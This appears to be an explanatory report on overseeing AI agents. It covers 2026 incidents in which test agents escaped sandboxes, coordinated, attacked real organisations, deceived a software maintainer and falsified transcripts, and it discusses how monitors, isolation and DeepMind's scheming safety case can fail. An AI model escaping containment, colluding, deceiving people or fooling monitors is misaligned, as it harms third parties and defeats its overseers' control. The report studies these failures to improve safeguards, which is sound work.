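Coral suggests having the operator approve methods rather than rely on a list of forbidden ones. This can cut the number of decisions, since one approval covers every later use of a method. But it works only if the approved methods are narrow. Many Claude Code users had approved every command that starts the programming language Python. An agent can write almost any program in Python, so the rule covered nearly everything. The newer default ignores such rules for that reason.

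### Where approval works

The same users who approve 97% of single commands reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting a task. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people do read plans and push back. Reviewing a plan is a much better use of a person's attention than approving yet another command after dozens of others, because the plan comes up once, in ordinary language, when changing course is still easy. It can't replace checks on the commands, because an agent may depart from its plan.

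Approvers also need information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. Anthropic's classifier sees what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanation, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse at spotting overreach. A human approver could similarly look at the action before reading the AI's reasons. For a target list, independent information would mean a recent satellite image or a map search. After the Minab strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies.

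Some actions don't need approval in advance because people can see and undo the mistakes. Claude Code edits files inside a project without asking, since developers normally keep earlier versions they can restore. Skipping approval for these actions saves the approver's attention for irreversible ones, where the approver must be able to see evidence of a mistake beforehand. In Minab, the target record did not show the error, and no one could undo the strike.

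The power to stop something is also of little use if the person holding it has strong reasons not to use it. When the classifier wrongly blocks a safe command, it usually does little harm because the agent tries another way. A commander under orders to open a war with an overwhelming attack has much more reason to let a doubtful target through. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military staff have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence behind a target, and that mistakes will follow.

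Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. After Minab, analysts would normally have gone through all the relevant intelligence in the third stage of a standard damage review. Cohen reports that this stage had not begun by early July, though one US official said a separate investigation was meant to replace it. Organisations can test their approvers before a disaster, as Anthropic did, by slipping a harmless fake in among the real requests and counting how many people refuse it, though Article 14 doesn't require this.

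## Isolated test environments and the agent incidents of 2026

When a developer runs thousands of AI agents at once, people cannot approve every command, so the developer relies on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. An agent in a sandbox may delete files or attack a program, but the damage should stay on a disposable computer. Plans for containing a superintelligence use the same idea, though they would have to contain a much more capable system.

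Sandboxes matter most in tests of dangerous abilities. A developer learns little about how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI therefore ran their hacking tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and relied on the sandbox for much of the protection those safeguards normally provide.

### What OpenAI's sandbox assumed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, for many tasks, the company turned off internet access and separated the agents so that each would work alone. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use one internal service that supplied it. This was a reasonable compromise, and it gave the agents much less access than connecting every sandbox to the internet would have.

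The barriers against internet access and contact between agents seemed separate, but both relied on the assumption that agents could use the service only to fetch software. The service had its own internet connection and many agents shared it, so misusing it could defeat both barriers at once. This made the service a possible source of common-cause failure.

In July 2026, agents under test escaped OpenAI's sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the activity. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated with one another when they should have been working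 alone, and about 700 that took part in the attack. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

### A repair that held for two days

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging notes with other agents and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they advised that the test didn't need to stop.

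On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the software service. The next day responders found that somebody or something had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the known weakness, revoked the agents' shared login, rebuilt the service and told its maker about the flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise another alert until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in.

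The repair blocked the route that OpenAI knew about, and the first three recorded attempts to reach outside sites after the rebuild failed. But the resumed tests used the same set of tasks and the same research model, so whatever had led agents to look for the first route could still lead them to look for a second. Leaving the agents' behaviour unchanged was a mistake similar to that of the website owner who kept improving a filter without fixing the flaw.

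Training had probably encouraged that behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The model had also been in training while the earlier route to the internet was open, and it kept what it had learned even after the service was rebuilt, which erased the agents' notes.

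The choice of tasks made things worse. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and the set's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% came from those 198, which make up only 22% of the set. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

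These figures suggest that agents looked elsewhere when they were stuck. They don't prove that all the agents' tasks were impossible, since a task that nobody has solved may still have a solution. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join in. Much of the effort was unnecessary even for cheating, because most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted. They continued because they expected a stricter check than the one OpenAI was using.

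The people who led the response on 5 July didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May and June. They treated the outage as a software flaw, and given what they knew, fixing it and restarting was a natural response. Someone who had connected the outage with the signs from May and June would have had good reason to keep the tests off until OpenAI understood why its agents kept communicating.

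OpenAI had also switched off protections that it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the standard instructions and software from its products made the model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI estimates that its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

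OpenAI had a reason to leave out instructions that make a model cautious, because they can lower its score and the test was supposed to measure the most the model could do. But a monitor that only watches wouldn't have changed the score, so OpenAI could have run one. OpenAI's estimate of how well the monitor would have worked is somewhat generous, because it tested the monitoring system it was using in August, after it had studied what the agents did.

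### Tests where the internet was already open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, this was the clearest case AISI had seen of an agent trying to deceive a real person without specific instructions to do so.

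AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed it to download tools. None of them tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI hadn't told them to stay away from real people or limited their internet use in any other way. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The gap is large, but the runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

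Errors in the setup sometimes led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, a situation similar to OpenAI's unsolved tasks. But in some runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly, so removing impossible tasks would have prevented only part of the problem.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

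| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | None | Open | None |
| How agents got access | They broke through the isolation | AISI gave it to them | Someone left it on by mistake |
| Time before anyone raised the alarm | 11 days after the second escape | About 3 days | Up to 7 months |

Stronger isolation might have helped OpenAI. Anthropic needed someone to check that its test environment was isolated at all. At AISI, no agent broke out of its test environment, so stronger isolation would have made no difference. The institute has to decide which outside sites a test needs and what agents may do there, and it now plans to require testers to justify internet access each time.

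Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, which was plausible because Claude had received false information about where it was. Anthropic changed its mind in September, after rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 saw clearer signs that the internet was real, it mentioned possible harm more often but behaved almost the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and were reckless in pursuing the task.

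In most of the reruns, one research model continued an attack that it had originally stopped after realising that the target was real. Anthropic had presented the original result as a possible sign of progress, but a single good outcome was poor evidence that the model would usually stop.

### The new measures

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all changed how they run tests. The main measures block different parts of the route to failure and depend on different things to work.

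| Measure | What it interrupts | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation | Actions reaching outside systems | Agents can't misuse any connection that remains |
| Monitoring | An attack in progress | The monitor recognises it and something stops the run |
| Training to stop | The search for a way around an impossible task | The model can tell when to stop, including in situations unlike its training |
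| 30-minute rule | Delay after an alert | The alert goes off, and serious harm takes longer than the response |

OpenAI has removed the software service from the sandboxes involved and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate sets of network controls. Removing the service is the cleanest change, because agents can't misuse a connection that doesn't exist. Some work still needs material from the web, which OpenAI will supply through a controlled cache. Agents in an unrelated training run misused this kind of connection in May, so the cache is the first place to look for the easiest remaining route.

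Before a test begins, Anthropic wants evidence that the sandbox will hold. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks outside testers to have the model itself try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This tests the sandbox against the same model it will have to contain.

The trial also has to be long enough. Suppose an agent has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of escaping in each run. A trial of 100 runs would have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a test of 20,000 runs would have an 86% chance of at least one escape. Anthropic asks testers to try at length because they may later run an exercise thousands of times.

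Monitoring can work even when nobody has anticipated the route to failure. It would have been useful in all three organisations' tests, including AISI's, where the isolation wasn't at fault. But a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the old incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

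Agents may interfere with the record too. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than a security team, so this isn't evidence of how well a monitor would do against an agent trying to evade it.

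Training a model to stop is the only one of the four measures that deals directly with the behaviour behind the July escapes. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A broken task may be hard to recognise, though. When testing whether a model can exploit a software flaw, even the testers may not know if a solution exists, and a model that gives up early will look less capable than it is. Anthropic and AISI also want testers to check beforehand that every task has a solution, which is a simpler fix where possible.

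There is some evidence that newer models behave better. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement but hasn't established the cause. The later models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so it is unclear how well the 30% figure predicts their behaviour on the real internet. Even a rate several times lower would be far too high for a developer to rely on training alone.

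Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", a small but well-aimed change. If somebody misconfigures the sandbox, the old sentence becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that the real internet is part of the exercise, while the new one remains correct. The new instruction still works only if the model obeys it, and Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and joined it anyway.

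OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies to the most severe alerts. If the staff on call can't establish in that time that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, much as a requirement to wait for approval does. If OpenAI had classed the 27 June alert as severe enough, the rule might have changed the decision that day, when staff confirmed that the activity was real but let the test continue.

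OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the whole response could take about an hour. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where agents took nearly 13 hours to go from their first foothold to controlling several groups of servers, but too slow for one of Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in roughly an hour. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the action before alerting a person. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

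One decision could still disable several of these layers. All three organisations had each removed several protections at once to measure a model's full ability, and a future team might do the same under pressure to get a clean result. OpenAI now requires monitoring in every test where a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. A rule like this is valuable mainly because it takes the decision away from the people running the test.

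So far, outsiders have had little chance to check whether the changes work. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of the attack. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned changes. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. The European Commission has asked both companies for information and may open formal investigations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). However, the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers accidents during a company's internal tests.

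The lack of a known incident is also only weak evidence that a sandbox held. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data from some US government websites (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*). In October it disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical but had taken months to discover (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Anthropic has searched more widely, scanning about 481 million transcripts, and found no further cases as serious as its first four.

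### Could better isolation have been enough?

On one reading, these incidents were ordinary security failures. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, argues that the basic security practices of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Sophos has an interest in this conclusion because it sells security products, but the evidence from Anthropic supports it. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, and believes that none of its incidents would have happened if internet access had been off as intended.

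Other observers think that AI companies can no longer rely so heavily on isolation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the companies can't guarantee containment with their present systems, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly a matter of routine fixes. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning and thinks it might be the last one people get.

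OpenAI's case is the best support for this second view. The company had tested its sandbox, but agents still got through by finding flaws that nobody had known about, and they did so again within two days of a repair. More careful engineering would have helped, especially if the software service had been further from the internet, but no tester can guarantee that a complicated system has no unknown flaws. That uncertainty is much more dangerous now that a model can search for flaws in thousands of parallel runs.

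The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the main safeguard missing at OpenAI was monitoring. If its monitors would have raised the alarm a day early, then OpenAI had a working safeguard available and hadn't used it. Monitoring would have mattered because the isolation failed. Anthropic's position is similar. It believes proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents, but it also wants Claude to behave acceptably when isolation fails, and its tests suggest the newer models don't yet do so reliably.

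## An outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

Isolation and monitoring are meant to limit the damage that a dangerous model can do. A developer can also argue that its model isn't capable enough to do serious damage. Google DeepMind made this argument in May 2025 about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Its paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the skills to cause severe harm by scheming, even if it were misaligned.

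Phuong and colleagues presented this as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case works as a safeguard only if it can change a decision, such as whether a company releases a model or lets its staff use it. In April 2026 six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which found important gaps in the argument.

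### Building a safety case and attacking it

Engineers write safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. One common notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), lays out the case as a tree with the main claim at the top. Arguments break that claim into smaller claims, and evidence supports the claims at the bottom. Each argument should have a side-warrant, which explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.

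Coral's password story in Yudkowsky's dialogue fits this form. The main claim is that no attacker will guess a password, and the smaller claims are about how hard the passwords are to guess and how many tries an attacker gets. The evidence might include a test of the rule that rejects attempts less than a second apart. The side-warrant is that attackers can guess only through the login screen, which is false if an attacker has copied the file of password hashes.

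The thief is a defeater, which is a specific doubt about the case. The reviewers used a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which separates rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a report that someone logged in without knowing the password. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If the engineers had tested the one-second rule on an older version of the software, the rule might still work, but the test would not be good evidence for it.

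According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), after naming a defeater, the team has to refute it, change the argument or the system, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. The case is incomplete until the team has done this for every defeater.

A safety case also needs a list of the ways the system could cause harm. One way to produce it is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. The analysts decide which losses to prevent, then map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. For every control action, they ask what would happen if it came too early, too late, when it shouldn't, or not at all, then look for possible causes of each error. This can reveal accidents in which no component breaks, such as when an operator presses the stop button too late because the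 alert was slow.

### DeepMind's two conditions

Phuong and colleagues considered three ways a scheming model might cause severe harm from inside the company: sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. They argued that all three require stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is the model's ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment.

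Let H mean that a misaligned model can cause severe harm, S that it has top human-level stealth and A that it has basic situational awareness. The argument is then:

H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

The argument is that severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, so it can't cause severe harm. The logic is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of the two premises.

DeepMind argued that a model would need stealth by comparing it with an employee. It said ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. It supported the need for situational awareness by citing what it called expert consensus, including work by Cotra and by Ngo and colleagues. The reviewers found that these sources show situational awareness matters for safety, but don't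 establish how much of it a model needs to cause severe harm. Ngo and colleagues also describe alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

DeepMind's argument treats the model as safe if it lacks either stealth or situational awareness. But a model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could make both results wrong together. If DeepMind were 90% sure that the model lacked stealth and 90% sure that it lacked situational awareness, and the two doubts were independent, it could be 99% sure that the model lacked at least one. With a common-cause failure like sandbagging, the real confidence could be much closer to 90%. DeepMind acknowledged the possibility of sandbagging but didn't rule it out.

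### What the tests measured

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent that can resolve tickets faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises any it finds. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit them. In Max Tokens, a situational awareness test, a setting severely limits how much the model can write at a time. The task needs a longer answer, so the model has to notice the limit and change its own configuration file.

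Google later ran the same tests on Gemini 3 Pro. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 3 of the 11 situational-awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, broadly similar to the performance of the Gemini 2.5 models. These results fit DeepMind's argument that its 2025 models lacked the two abilities, at least as the tests measured them.

The reviewers thought the tests supported a narrower conclusion. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests check whether the model realises that it must edit a configuration file. The other two involve a broken tool and reading logs, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it knows a good deal about its situation.

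The reviewers found two of the stealth tests informative. In one, the model must cover its tracks, and in the other, it must phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. The customer support test is harder to interpret, because a model that plans poorly would fail it too. Two more tests gave weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these, models steered a person to a wrong decision without detection 35–56% of the time.

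The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities these tests measured, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities it would need to scheme in real use. This is a reasonable reading, although it rests on the reviewers' judgement. They tried weighing the evidence with likelihood ratios but decided the numbers would be too subjective to publish.

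The reviewers also argued that no set of tests like this could be enough for a system that might cause severe harm. Safety-critical industries typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each challenge. If a model fails all 50, its true success rate on that challenge could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion failed attempts, and the result would apply only to that challenge. No AI developer could meet this standard by testing alone, so the reviewers wanted other kinds of evidence, such as studies of what happens inside the model and checks on how the company makes changes.

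### The reviewers' own failure routes

Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months. They read the case separately before discussing it, to avoid influencing one another. Following Leveson's advice, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, which counteracts a developer's tendency to look for evidence that it is safe.

The reviewers also mapped eleven parts of the system, including the people who assign tasks, the people who review the work, the model's memory, its tools and the software that monitors it. DeepMind's tests had mostly covered one part, the model itself. The reviewers then worked out for themselves how the system could fail and compared those routes with DeepMind's two conditions.

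| Failure route | Must the model be misaligned? | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model weakens safety systems, and a later model exploits the gaps | Yes | Generally not needed | Probably needed |
| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems | No | Not needed | Not needed |
| A model attacks directly | Yes | Less than DeepMind assumed | Less than DeepMind assumed |
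| An employee mistakenly gives a model too much access | Not necessarily | Helpful | Helpful |

On the first route, a model helping to write a program that scans code for security flaws might add a rule to skip certain files. A busy reviewer might approve such a small change. Months later, a more capable model could exploit flaws in the skipped files. Google uses AI to write code for its own systems, so a model may be helping to build the tools that will monitor its successors.

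On the direct route, the surrounding software can supply some of what the model lacks. The model's instructions and memory may describe the company's systems, so it doesn't have to work them out. A series of harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack even if a monitor would flag none of them. The reviewers' main example of an employee's mistake is a researcher who tests an agent in a sandbox with a powerful account and open internet access. The agent incidents of 2026 made this setup much easier to imagine.

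The second and fourth routes are real risks, but either could happen without a model scheming. They show that DeepMind's case doesn't cover every danger, not that its claim about scheming is wrong. The first and third routes challenge that claim directly. However, the reviewers found these routes by brainstorming, and their plausibility ratings, such as "low-to-moderate" for the first, are expert guesses.

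### Do accidents count against a claim about scheming?

The reviewers' best-known counterexamples are two accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration update, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop one bad change to a system that could do a lot of damage, so the harm did not require stealth.

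DeepMind claims in its case that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The CrowdStrike outage refutes this if taken literally. DeepMind could reply that it meant people who cause harm deliberately, but its headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is not limited to scheming. The reviewers asked DeepMind about the headline claim before they started, and understood that the broad wording was intentional. Accidents that got past oversight are therefore relevant, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

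Accidents matter even if the claim covers only scheming, because a saboteur could make the same faulty change on purpose and it would look like a mistake. If a faulty change can get past the checks by accident, a saboteur should find it easier to get one through, since it can pick the change most likely to work. This is the difference between Murphy's computer, where faults happen by chance, and Satan's computer, where an adversary chooses them.

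But the accidents show only that a single destructive act may need little stealth. A saboteur would still have to know the company's systems well enough to find a change that does enough damage, and may get only one chance because the company will investigate afterwards. A plan to gain lasting control over a company would need many steps, and the model would have to hide most of them.

A better counterexample appears only briefly in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after its trader Jérôme Kerviel hid unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. He was deliberately evading oversight, and the loss was far larger than Knight Capital's. DeepMind could answer that he must have been one of the rare people with exceptional stealth, but the reviewers don't think the fraud required it. If everyone who succeeds counts as exceptionally skilled, the claim is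 true by definition and is no evidence of how hard the oversight is to beat.

Losing the stealth condition would seriously weaken DeepMind's argument. If some severe harm requires situational awareness but not stealth, the first line becomes H → A, and a model's failure on the stealth tests no longer shows that it is safe. The argument then depends entirely on the situational-awareness tests, most of which measure the same thing.

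The result also depends on how much harm counts as "severe", which Phuong and colleagues didn't define. The reviewers set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident, based on a New York law and British government guidance. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, so by the reviewers' own definition only CrowdStrike is an example of severe harm. In DeepMind's wider safety plan, Shah and colleagues describe severe harms as those that "significantly harm humanity" and leave the exact threshold to society. Under that description, even a computer outage costing billions might not qualify. DeepMind could have avoided much of this dispute by setting a numerical threshold.

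### Where the case applies, and for how long

DeepMind wrote that the case covered "internal deployment", but didn't say which staff would use the model or for what. Google has about 185,000 employees, and its Android system has 3.8 billion users. A model that helps a few researchers can do much less damage than one that writes updates for Android, so the same test results might be good enough for the first use but not the second.

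DeepMind also expected the safety case to hold for "immediate successors" within four months, but didn't name a test result that would end it sooner. This matters because developers are trying to build the abilities that DeepMind argues the model lacks. Understanding its situation makes an agent more useful, and so do many of the skills involved in stealth, such as planning and anticipating what people will think. Improving the product could therefore undermine the safety case even if nobody makes a mistake.

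The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already named ten of them. For example, it acknowledged that an AI might act faster than the people overseeing it, and that to save money, companies might oversee AI less closely than they oversee staff. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future, but didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

The reviewers praise DeepMind for making its tests public and being open about its doubts. They call the tests thoughtful and the argument clear, and find it more explicit than most public explanations of why a model is safe to use. They say the gaps in the argument reflect the state of the field. Outsiders would have had much less to criticise if DeepMind had published only a reassuring summary.

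Some of the criticism also depends on what the case was for. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make a decision or had meant it as research, but they judged it by the very strict standards of a decision. For instance, they wanted proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, which nobody yet knows how to provide. Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped develop the method, so the review isn't an independent test of how well the method works. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review doesn't include a response.

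### How Google has used the argument since

There is good reason to doubt that the published case influenced the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google released the model in late March 2025 and Phuong and colleagues' paper came out in May. Google may have had the argument internally before the launch, however. Fortune (2025) reported that the model came out without a safety report, which critics said broke Google's public commitments.

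By November 2025, Google was relying on this argument. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google accepted that this could affect users, but concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. Since Google used the argument to help justify setting aside a worrying result, it is fair to hold it to a higher standard than an argument made only for research.

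The argument became more important in April 2026, when Google revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its rules for handling severe risks. The framework sets a formal level for stealth and situational awareness. If a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including from the model's use inside the company. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable. Tests that wrongly put a model below the stealth and situational awareness level could therefore remove the main reason for examining it more closely.

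The new framework fills some of the gaps. It defines internal deployment as use by Google employees and singles out high-risk uses such as building security infrastructure. It still gives no figure for severe harm. Google published the framework ten days before the review, so it can't be a response to the review's published version.

Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then its most capable models, hadn't reached any of the levels. According to thezvi's blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, which criticises the company for giving few details, Gemini 3.1 Pro had done better than its predecessor on the misalignment tests, but Google judged it too inconsistent. Inconsistency is only partly reassuring. A model that often fails at stealth will probably get caught, but it could still do harm if a single success is enough.

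Google has also started collecting other kinds of evidence. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini models would scheme, rather than whether they could. The models were given coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, with opportunities to misbehave. They didn't scheme unprompted, but sometimes did when their instructions gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently. They rarely showed signs of recognising a test, which makes the good results more believable. Google also now considers sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in at least one area. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on it in the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

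### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The six reviewers worked mainly from public documents. METR has had much better access to Anthropic's safety arguments. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by these models was very low but not negligible.

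Access like this lets a reviewer check whether the public version leaves out anything important, and gives the developer a chance to fix problems. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic shared on 3 March, after METR had reviewed one from February. METR found the evidence generally clear, said more analysis would help in some places, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the newer version. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had no such exchange. They wrote that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

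METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. METR had good access, and it found that the argument omitted a route to failure in which AI speeds up research substantially before fully automating it. METR said this could also contribute to catastrophic risk. It was also sceptical of survey evidence in the report, because its own earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

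Anthropic's argument had a clearer limit than DeepMind's, since it applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. But by the time METR published its review in May 2026, Anthropic had also developed Claude Mythos Preview, which the argument didn't cover. A single round of reviewing DeepMind's case took about four months of one person's work. Unless reviewers start before a model is finished, they may be assessing an argument about a model the company has already surpassed.

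Outside review also remains largely voluntary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early 2026 pilot in which Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part, and which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the four companies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

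## Air gaps, Faraday cages and emergency shutdown against a superintelligence

Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak to do severe harm. That argument wouldn't apply to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost every kind of thinking. If such a system tried to do harm, people would need barriers it couldn't figure out how to get past, or a way to shut it down.

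Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at the American think tank RAND, argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their 2025 report, that a superintelligence would still have to obey the limits of physics, computation and information theory. They hypothesise that safeguards based on those limits could stop an attack, or at least slow and expose it so that people had time to respond, but they say this still needs testing.

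### Limits that intelligence can't remove

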